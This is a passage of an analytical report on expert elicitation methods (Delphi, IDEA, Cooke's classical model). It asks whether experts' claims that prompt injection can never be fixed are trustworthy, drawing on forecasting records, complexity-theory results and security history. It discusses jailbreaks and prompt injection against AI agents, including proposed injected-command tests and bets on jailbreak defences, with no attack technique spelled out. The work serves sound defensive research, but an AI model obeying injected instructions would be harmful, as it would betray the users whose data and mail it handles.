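Delphi can't make experts' opinions independent if they all learned from the same papers. From the second round on, the experts also see what the rest of the panel thinks. When students in Zurich were shown their group's estimates, their own estimates converged, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. A narrower spread in the last round is therefore weak evidence that the panel has got closer to the truth, and a careful report would include the first-round answers too.

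### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a modified Delphi process. The main differences from standard Delphi are that the experts talk to each other and are not asked to agree.

In the first step, each expert studies the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. Working alone prevents cascades, as it does in Delphi. Asking for the limits before the best guess helps reduce overconfidence, because people who start from a single number tend to put too narrow a range around it.

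The experts then see each other's estimates and discuss why they differ. The discussion should bring out information that only some of them had, and it also reveals where they have understood the question differently. Afterwards everyone makes a second estimate in private, so anyone who kept quiet to avoid an argument can still disagree.

Finally, an analyst combines the estimates, often by averaging them. This replaces the drafting session, so the experts don't have to negotiate wording, and a dissenter's number counts as much as anyone else's. Before this, the analyst has to make the ranges comparable. If someone is 60 percent sure that a figure lies between 80 and 130, and their best guess is 100, a simple method stretches each side of the range by 90/60 to get a 90 percent range of 70 to 145.

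### Cooke's classical model

A panel can follow either procedure perfectly and still consist of people who are bad at estimating. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts first. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. The analyst takes an expert's stated probabilities as a claim about the world and checks it against data.

In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Cooke and Michael Oppenheimer, applied the method to the ice sheets, which had been a problem for the IPCC's 2007 report. They asked 22 specialists how much the ice would add to sea level by dates up to 2300. The specialists' disagreement widened the published range instead of leaving a gap in it.

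The experts first answer test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50 percent chance for the second and a 95 percent chance for the third. The three values mark out four intervals, and over many questions the true values should fall into them in the proportions 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent.

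Suppose an expert answers ten test questions with these results:

| Where the true value fell | Expected number | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 2 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 3 |

The expert was 90 percent sure of each range from the 5% value to the 95% value, yet half of the true values fell outside. To find out how easily bad luck could explain this, the analyst calculates

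T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where N is the number of test questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in interval k, pₖ is the share that should have, and ln is the natural logarithm. T is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. Here

T = 20 × [0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)] ≈ 10.6

The calibration score, C, is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of intervals) would be at least as large as T. For this expert, C is about 0.014, which means that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly about 14 times in a thousand, although the approximation is crude with so few questions.

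An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also has an information score. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and adds 10 percent at each end. The score is

I = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rᵢₖ)

where rᵢₖ is the fraction of that overall range which the expert's interval k takes up on question i. It is zero for somebody who spreads their probability evenly over the whole range, and it rises as they concentrate it. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives the values 20, 30 and 50 scores about 0.86 on that question. One who gives 10, 50 and 90 scores about 0.04.

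The expert's weight, w, is then proportional to the product of the two scores:

w ∝ C × I if C is at least α, and w = 0 otherwise

The analyst scales the weights so that they add up to one. The cut-off, α, is the value that gives the combined panel its best score on the test questions.

Calibration usually has the larger effect on the product. Suppose that the expert in the table is always as precise as the first of those two examples, while a colleague is always as vague as the second but has 1, 4, 5 and 0 true values in the four intervals. The colleague's calibration score is about 0.68, which gives the colleague about twice the expert's weight despite the much vaguer answers. If the cut-off is 0.05, the expert in the table gets no weight, regardless of reputation.

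### Does performance weighting help?

The case for testing experts is strong. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* covers 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, and fewer than a third of the individual experts in them were statistically accurate on questions from their own fields.

It is harder to establish whether the weights improve on a plain average. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one of the same 33 studies. In an older set of 45 studies, it did so in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, a 2022 paper on another use of elicitation, points out that the older comparison judged the methods by the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights, and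 on the same test questions. The paper also notes that relying on the best-scoring expert did at least as well in many cases, since Cooke's method beat both that approach and equal weighting in only 27 of the 45 studies.

Colson and Cooke used cross-validation to avoid scoring the panel on the same questions that set its weights. They set the weights using some of the test questions, scored the combined panel on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. With 80 percent of the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do at least this well about one time in a thousand.

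That is good evidence, but the performance-weighted panels did better because they were more precise. On the held-back questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted panels but less well calibrated. A hospital that mostly wants to avoid nasty surprises might reasonably prefer the equally weighted panels' wider, better-calibrated ranges. The held-back questions also came from the same studies as the others, so they can't show whether an expert's skill carries over to other kinds of question.

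*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites research in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. How equal weights compare probably depends on who is on the panel. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which applies Cooke's weights to groups of language models, reports that simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added.

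Critics such as Robert Clemen have also objected that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, one under which people do best by stating what they really believe. An expert whose ranges had contained every true value so far could improve their score by deliberately giving absurd values on a question or two. The weights can also change a lot with the choice of test questions.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, adds an objection that matters for AI security, which is that the chi-squared calculation assumes the test questions are independent. If one unexpected event moves many of the answers in the same direction, a perfectly calibrated expert will miss all those questions together and look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have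 rejected 5 percent. In three real social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

If the ten questions in the worked example overlapped so much that they counted as only six independent ones, T would fall to 6.4 and the calibration score would rise from 0.014 to about 0.095, which is above a cut-off of 0.05. Test questions about prompt injection would probably overlap at least this much. For example, an expert asked how often attacks succeed against ten current models would get all ten answers wrong for the same reason if they hadn't heard about a new training method that all ten developers had adopted.

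### A Delphi study with 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study on 24 kinds of AI risk. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 people completed the three online rounds, held between September and November 2025. Between rounds the experts saw each other's anonymous comments and charts of the panel's answers.

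Unlike the meetings in the last section, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus numerically. For ratings of who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, at least 90 percent of the answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 percent had to fall on the median itself. (A supplement gives the second threshold as 50 percent, so an item with 55 percent on the median would pass under one version and fail under the other.) One expert in ten can still hold the opposite view under this rule, but anyone can check the result by recounting the answers, which isn't possible with "points of broad consensus".

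The panel agreed most at the extremes of the scale. It reached consensus on 81 percent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

To rate the severity of the risks, Saeri and colleagues had each expert divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, rather than applying the consensus rule. If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. For weapons and cyberattacks the average was 21 percent, falling to 12 percent if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. The experts disagreed sharply about these outcomes, so the averages don't describe a shared opinion.

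The main text doesn't show how much the ratings changed from round to round, so a reader can't tell how much of the consensus existed in September and how much formed after the experts had seen the charts. The data are public, so someone could check this.

The study also provides little evidence on whether any risk is permanent. Saeri and colleagues asked what could go wrong and who should deal with it, but not which countermeasures would work. In a comment explaining a rating, one expert wrote that cyberattacks would be "a permanent fixture" of AI risk, but nobody asked the other experts whether they agreed.

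The same people are involved here too. Many of the study's authors served on its panel. The authors include Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore document, and Malcolm Murray, who led an elicitation on cybercrime released in December 2025.

### Nine experts on ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that elicitation. The team wanted to know how much AI would help criminals who break into a small or medium-sized company, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. They followed the IDEA protocol with nine security experts, out of 43 they had approached.

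The team broke the crime into ten quantities, such as the number of gangs, the number of attacks per gang each year, the chance of getting through each stage of an attack, and the cost to the victim. The experts estimated each quantity for hypothetical AI systems at five levels of ability, defined by the hardest task the system could solve in a published test of hacking skills. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving a range and a reason for each. Between the two rounds, they met in an online workshop run by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

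Workshop participants raised points that a survey could easily have missed. Some said that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical, and that the LockBit gang had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, a requirement AI can't do much about. Others replied that newcomers could work alone with old, freely available ransomware code.

The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the losses, than for probabilities. Disagreement about the quantities also grew as the imaginary AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues caution that part of the gap may be arithmetic, because a probability can't exceed 1 while the number of gangs has no such limit. Even so, experts asked only how likely an attack is to succeed may give fairly similar answers while disagreeing enormously about the damage.

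Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people who took the disagreement seriously might. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. This check doesn't test calibration, because all nine experts could be wrong. The team couldn't score the estimates because nobody has data linking scores on a hacking test to the number of ransomware gangs, so it gave every expert equal weight. It advised against using the exact figures to make decisions.

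Murray and colleagues assumed that criminals could get past an AI system's safeguards, because leading models could still be jailbroken. They suggested that later versions of their analysis could include the probability that the safeguards hold. If a panel estimated that probability for a stated year, the claim that jailbreaks can't be fixed would enter the analysis as a number, and readers could see how much it affected the total.

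### Language models as panellists

Human panels are slow and expensive, so Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing the experts with language models. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and used another copy as the facilitator.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels of simulated experts on questions with known answers. They showed each panel the scores of various AI agents on a set of hacking tasks and asked it to estimate a score they had held back. The two leading models they used, both from 2025, were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the ranges that the simulated experts called plausible contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

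Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts, including the one on ransomware. The simulated panels mostly came close to the human medians on probabilities, but diverged on counts, such as the number of gangs, and on distant dates. For 2050 with strong warming, the simulated panels' median estimate of sea-level rise from ice sheets was about half the human experts' median.

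The wording of a question caused one disagreement. The briefing on ransomware said that 30 percent of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 30 percent of $550,000, which is the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz restated the question, one model's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median. A question containing the word "unfixable" is likely to be even easier to misread than this one about dollars.

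The experiment also shows that changing a model's role makes little difference to its answers. Before any feedback, different roles played by the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, and after feedback only 0.5. Different models playing the same role were still 4.4 points apart after feedback. Five roles on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement after feedback is very weak evidence that their answer is right. Human experts converge too, though less completely. Lorenz and Fritz found that the spread of the nine ransomware experts' answers fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds on the measure they used.

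### Turning "never" into dated questions

Every method in this section works best when the answer eventually becomes known. Cooke's model uses known answers to weight the experts, and Lorenz and Fritz needed such answers to find that their panels' ranges were too narrow. There is no date on which anyone could confirm the claim "Prompt injection will never be fixed". A panel could give it a probability of 90 percent after three careful rounds, and no one would ever learn whether the panel's 90 percent estimates are reliable.

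Test questions help only partly. An analyst could ask the experts how often certain attacks succeeded in an experiment with unpublished results. Good answers would show that an expert knows how current models behave, which is useful, but not that they can predict what engineers will have built by 2040.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues make a related point about vague words. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, they argue, whereas if a forecast of a tenfold rise fails to come true, people can go back and look for the mistake. A panel can get the same benefit by replacing "never" with questions that have a deadline and a measure. The claim that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated could become these three:

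1. In the second half of 2028, an organiser will hold a 60-day public contest with a $1 million prize against the best-defended email agent on sale, and will tell entrants how its defences work. What is the probability that nobody gets the agent to send a private file to an outsider?
2. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2029, at least one of the five most widely used AI models will separate instructions from data by some mechanism other than training, in the opinion of three named reviewers?
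3. Testers will give the best email agent on sale on 31 December 2027 a fixed set of 1,000 everyday tasks. Each will contain an injected command that the testers have adapted to the agent's defences. In what percentage of the tasks will the agent carry out the command? (Give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.)

The contest tests the perfect-defence reading as closely as any test can. The question about mechanisms covers the architecture reading. Answers to the last question provide the figure a buyer needs for the acceptable-risk reading.

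Juliette Pluto's prediction about newspaper stories showed that the details matter. Somebody has to promise to hold the contest, because if it never takes place, that will look like a failure of the defences. Somebody also has to choose the reviewers and tasks before the experts answer, and decide who will judge which agent is best.

These questions may reveal disagreement among experts who would have signed the same statement. One expert might put the chance of an unbeaten agent at 2 percent, the chance of a new mechanism at 30 percent, and the median share of successful attacks at half a percent. Another might answer 2 percent, 3 percent and 20 percent. Only the second expert's answers give the hospital a reason to keep agents away from its mail.

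The panel could also answer each question for several deadlines, the first six months away. The early results would show whose probabilities deserve more weight for the later deadlines. Calleo's objection still applies fully, though, because a single breakthrough could settle most of the questions at once.

Even a perfect record on forecasts with short deadlines would be weak evidence that an expert is right to say a problem will never be solved. Suppose one expert thinks each year brings a 5 percent chance of an adequate defence, while another thinks such a defence is impossible. The first gives an 8 percent chance that 50 years will pass without one, and the second gives 100 percent. Over three years their forecasts are much closer, at 86 and 100 percent. Three years without a defence would therefore favour the second expert by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

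## How often experts are right that something cannot be done

It is too early to judge the claim that prompt injection will never be fixed. But experts have called many other things impossible, and some of those claims are old enough to check.

The best-known record comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years collecting political and economic forecasts and comparing them with what happened. A review of his later book *Superforecasting* puts the total at 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. *Expert Political Judgment* describes the typical method, in which an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15 percent of the events experts had declared impossible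 or nearly impossible happened anyway, that more than a quarter of their sure things did not happen, and that years of experience made no difference to accuracy.

When these experts called something impossible, they were right about 85 percent of the time. The scale may explain part of the shortfall. Working in whole points, an expert who thought an event had a 4 percent chance had to give it zero. Even a perfectly calibrated panel would have seen a few of its "impossible" events occur, though not 15 percent of them.

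Most of the forecasts had deadlines of one to five years, and "never" allows much more time for a surprise. People also tend to underestimate how small chances add up. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe a shortcut in which people take the probability for one year and use it for a whole century. If the chance is f each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in T years is

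P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A researcher who sees a 3 percent chance each year of an adequate defence against prompt injection should put the chance of one within 30 years at 60 percent. But 3 percent feels close to zero, so the same researcher might sign a statement that the problem is permanent.

Tetlock and colleagues say reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, but the study did not show that they did no better than chance. The 2023 paper also scores some forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. The samples were small and the forecasters were rushed, so this is only weak evidence that expertise can improve forecasts decades ahead in one subject but not in a neighbouring one.

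### Forecasts of AI progress

A claim that prompt injection is unfixable is a forecast about technology, so the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a closer comparison than Tetlock's experts, who forecast politics. The tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

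Four of those questions asked how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
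| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the people with the best forecasting records underestimated it more. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. The forecasters also overestimated some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did.

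Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a simple forecast that nothing would change. People who did well on these questions did not tend toward any particular view of the long-term risks, so a good short-run record gave almost no help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

### When to trust experience

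*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had a real opportunity to learn its regularities. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions even though Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the failures of expert intuition and Klein had spent much of his studying its successes.

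Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. By contrast, when Kahneman was a psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein conclude that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

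People who attack language models are more like the nurses, because they try a prompt, see within seconds whether it worked, and do this thousands of times. They should be good at judging whether a new defence will fail, and perhaps at guessing how long it will last. They need to correct those guesses regularly because the patterns they learn from change. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months.

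No attacker has had comparable practice at judging whether a security problem can ever be fixed. To get it, an attacker would have to follow dozens of problems for decades, write down in advance which ones would prove unfixable, and find out which predictions were right. Mathematicians and computer scientists also make claims about what can never be done, and in 2026 they found out all at once whether many of those claims were right.

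### What complexity theorists believed

Complexity theory is the study of how much work a computer must do to solve a problem. Its central question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most researchers think it can't (P ≠ NP), meaning that no fast method exists for some of these problems, but they have no proof.

William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled researchers three times on whether P = NP. The share who answered P ≠ NP was 61 percent in the poll he published in 2002, 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. *Guess Which Way* (2024) takes this as growing confidence, but the full figures, in Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019), suggest that the rise came almost entirely from the disappearance of "don't know" and other unusual answers. In 2002, 22 percent said they didn't know.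 By 2012 hardly anyone gave that answer, and the 2019 poll used an online form that seemed designed for yes-or-no answers. Among people who picked a side, the share for P ≠ NP was 87, 91 and 88 percent in the three polls. Gasarch wasn't sure whether the field had matured or the form had discouraged other answers.

In a 2019 poll, 99 percent of respondents known to have thought hard about the problem answered P ≠ NP. But a yes-or-no poll doesn't show how sure respondents are, so two experts can give the same answer with very different confidence. In 2018 Ryan Williams, a leading complexity theorist, published a probability of only 80 percent for P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, replied in *NP is Hard* (2018) that the 20 percent this left for P = NP was nearly 20 points too high.

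Williams also gave even odds that two smaller classes of problem, NC¹ and TC⁰, are the same, according to *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019). He put 80 percent on another equality, NEXP = coNEXP, that Fortnow found hard to imagine. P versus NP remains open, so nobody can yet say whether Williams or Fortnow was better calibrated on it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the 3-SAT problem, a computer gets a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and must decide whether any set of answers satisfies them all. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero. A claim of impossibility stronger than ETH has been disproved.

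Accounts of what experts believed about the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) differ. Gasarch called it "widely believed" in a blog post drafted around 2024. A seminar abstract, the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, said there was "no consensus" on either ETH or a stronger version called SETH. *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (2020) said the case for both had become less clear. Paul Beame, a complexity theorist, commented in Gasarch's third poll that SETH might plausibly be false and suggested asking people about it, which Gasarch had not done for either hypothesis.

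In October 2026 OpenAI refuted ETH, and SETH with it, using a method that solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring constants. A few days later Gasarch published his old draft, though it was "dated". The draft gave three reasons for believing ETH: many people had looked for a faster method and failed, no deeper theorem supported it, and in his opinion it was true. Only the first counts as evidence, and much of the case that prompt injection is unfixable likewise rests on people having tried and failed to fix it. The posts from that autumn on the blog Gasarch shares with Fortnow, up to Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), are a good record of two experts finding out which of their beliefs were wrong.

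The refutation has little practical effect so far. If the missing constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the coefficient of n in the exponent is still 0.97 for a formula with a million variables. It falls to 0.66 only at 2^100 variables, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects the new method will never beat the programs engineers already use. An impossibility claim can therefore be mathematically false and still be a sound guide for the people who relied on it.

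### Confirmed and overturned

Other beliefs also turned out to be wrong that year. In the 3SUM problem, a computer looks for three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Gasarch's draft reported that it was widely believed no method could do much better than n² steps for a list of n numbers. Anthropic found one that takes n^1.9992, which would save about 1.6 percent of the work on a billion numbers if nothing else changed. Two older conjectures were also disproved. One was the Jacobian conjecture, about when formulas built from polynomials can be reversed, and the other was Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

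Experts were right about some harder questions. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is true, and so is VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication.

| Belief | Opinion beforehand | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Widely believed by one account, no consensus by another | Overturned |
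| 3SUM needs about n² steps | Widely believed | Overturned, narrowly |
| Finding all shortest routes in a network needs about n³ steps | Widely believed | Overturned, narrowly, for whole-number distances |
| Jacobian conjecture | Not in Gasarch's polls | Overturned in three or more dimensions |
| Unit distance conjecture | Not in Gasarch's polls | Overturned |
| Riemann hypothesis | Mostly believed, with some doubters | Confirmed |
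| VP ≠ VNP | Mostly believed, like P ≠ NP | Confirmed |
| Unique Games Conjecture, on how hard it is to find approximate solutions | Divided | Confirmed |
| L = RL (random choices don't help a computer with very little memory) | Some doubt by 2019 | Confirmed |
| Erdős–Turán conjecture, on evenly spaced numbers in large sets | Thought far out of reach | Confirmed |

The table includes only problems that somebody managed to settle, so its even split of five right and five wrong doesn't show that experts are right half the time. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, with results reported on 372 families of them, some only partial. Fortnow estimated that it solved under 10 percent. The table also leaves out P ≠ NP, the belief that experts hold most firmly.

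Overturning a claim of impossibility is also usually easier than confirming one. As Fortnow pointed out in 2018, one algorithm is enough to show that a faster method exists, while proving that none exists means ruling out infinitely many. Suppose experts believe 1,000 such claims and are right about 900. If researchers then settle half of the false claims but only 5 percent of the true ones, they will overturn 50 and confirm 45. Someone who counted only the settled cases would conclude that the experts were wrong more often than right, even though they were right about 90 percent of the claims.

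Authors arguing against a consensus can worsen the bias by choosing which examples to cite. Fortnow compared this to buying a lottery ticket because other people have won. In the same 2018 post, he argued that complexity theory had seen no major surprises since the early 1990s, which was a fair description of the record but didn't protect the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

*Watching Over the Zeroes* (2018) describes the Mertens conjecture, which says that a certain running total over the first n whole numbers never exceeds the square root of n. It held for every number anyone had tried, and a proof of it would also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele showed that it fails for some n. They credited better algorithms as well as faster computers.

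Still, some unproved beliefs deserve better than even odds. Barak (2012) argues in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* that researchers who ignore all evidence short of proof will learn the truth more slowly. He largely agrees with the theorist Scott Aaronson that scientists in other fields would have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature by now.

### Wrong about the timing

In his blog posts, Gasarch was often right, or at least undecided, about what was true, but wrong about what anyone would manage to prove. He titled one post "Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were". The Erdős–Turán conjecture says that a set of whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of any length if the sum of their reciprocals is infinite. Mathematicians had proved it for runs of three, and Gasarch thought that anything beyond four was out of reach, but AI proved it for every length.

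After OpenAI found a way to multiply n-by-n grids of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, Gasarch expected either a faster method or a long period without new results. He writes that "it never occurred to me" that someone would prove that 2.25 was the lowest possible exponent. OpenAI proved it within weeks for methods that use only ordinary arithmetic. In 2019, when work on L = RL had slowed down, he wondered whether the claim might be false. It turned out to be true, and work had slowed because it was difficult to prove.

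Slow progress can mislead experts about whether something is possible, as well as about when it will happen. If this is also true in security, experts who call a problem "unfixable" deserve more trust when they mean that it can't be fixed in current architectures than when they mean that nobody will fix it by a certain date. A researcher may understand exactly why current models confuse instructions with data but have no idea what a lab will build in three years.

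### Security problems that looked permanent

Several security problems that once looked permanent have become much less serious, in different ways, though security has no equivalent of a proof checker that could confirm on a particular day that a problem is solved.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack on compilers, the programs that turn the code a programmer writes into the code a machine runs. His altered compiler added a secret password to the login program. It also recognised its own source code, so when someone used it to build a new compiler, it put both behaviours into the new one. Thompson could then delete every trace of the attack from the source code. The back door would remain even if programmers read all the source code, found nothing and rebuilt everything.

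David A. Wheeler published an answer to Thompson's attack in 2005 and expanded it in 2009. The defender builds the suspect compiler's clean source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. If the suspect compiler was really built from that source and the process is deterministic, the final version should match it bit for bit. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, though the test can miss the attack if the second compiler contains the same trick. Thompson was right that reading source code isn't enough, but Wheeler dropped the assumption that the defender has only one compiler.

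Memory errors are a bigger problem with a similar history. Programs in the languages C and C++ can write past the end of the space reserved for a piece of data, and attackers have used this since the 1980s to take over computers. In 2013 László Szekeres and colleagues called their survey of the subject *Eternal War in Memory*. Languages that prevent most such errors already existed, but companies had enormous amounts of C and C++ and good reasons to keep using it. Google then began writing most new Android code in safer languages, and reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent. This happened without anyone fixing C, so an expert could have been right that C would stay unsafe but wrong to expect the same of phones.

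Other problems have lasted. In 1973 Butler Lampson pointed out that a program forbidden to communicate can still leak secrets through side effects, such as how busy it keeps the computer. Engineers have never eliminated these covert channels. The US Defense Department settled for limiting them, and its 1985 standard for secure computers treated a channel slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. In 2018 the Spectre attacks showed that ordinary processors leaked data through the timing of memory access.

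Phishing, in which a criminal tricks somebody into giving up a password or sending money, is still common. A physical security key won't stop an employee from paying a fake invoice, but it does protect accounts, because it only works on the website where its owner registered it, and a convincing fake site can't use it to log in. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017.

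Prompt injection's closest technical relative may be the adversarial example. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to a person, could make an AI system mislabel it. Many defences followed, and attackers broke most of them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting such changes in one paper. In 2025 Carlini and others defeated 12 defences for language models. Training on altered pictures has helped, but nobody has made image recognition as hard to fool as human eyesight.

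These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they do suggest where to look for a fix. Wheeler, Google's Android team and the designers of security keys all changed what surrounded the weak component, or replaced it, rather than repairing it. The history is therefore more encouraging for efforts to restrict an agent's powers than for efforts to build a model that never obeys the wrong text. The fixes also took more than 20 years for compilers and over 30 for memory errors, so this history offers little reassurance to a hospital buying software now.

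### Bets on a fix

In June 2024 Davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, publicly predicted that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of that year, citing a new training method called circuit breakers. People could bet play money on the prediction in *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024), a market on the forecasting site Manifold.

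The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the circuit-breakers paper, told the traders that three models were still unbroken in a jailbreaking contest with about 500 entrants. Another commenter replied that models from the same family refused to explain how to grow roses. In mid-December the price was 4 percent. A year later Davies reported that every leading model tested could still be jailbroken. Experts can be wrong when they predict a fix as well as when they rule one out, but a predicted fix can be checked sooner if the prediction includes a date.

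Traders in a later market, *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, were far more hopeful. In 2025 they gave an 83 percent chance that a leading, publicly downloadable model would reliably withstand both jailbreaks and prompt injection by the start of 2030. This is weak evidence, because there were only seven traders and the page listed 116 units of play money, when the site was offering new users 1,000.

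The prices for different dates are also hard to reconcile. They were 22 percent for the start of 2026, then 51, 57, 76 and 83 percent for the following years. If no such model appears by the start of 2026, these prices imply that the chance of one appearing during that year is (51 − 22) / (100 − 22), or 37 percent. The same calculation gives 12 percent for 2027, 44 for 2028 and 29 for 2029. It is hard to see why a breakthrough should be unlikely in 2027 and almost four times as likely a year later. A handful of small bets on separate dates would produce this sort of pattern.

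The first date appears to have passed without a winner. In December 2025, Davies said downloadable models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Even a busy market at 83 percent wouldn't contradict the experts who say that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Its rules require only the sort of reliability that Linux and Chrome have, and people find new vulnerabilities in both all the time.

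### Searching for a fix with AI

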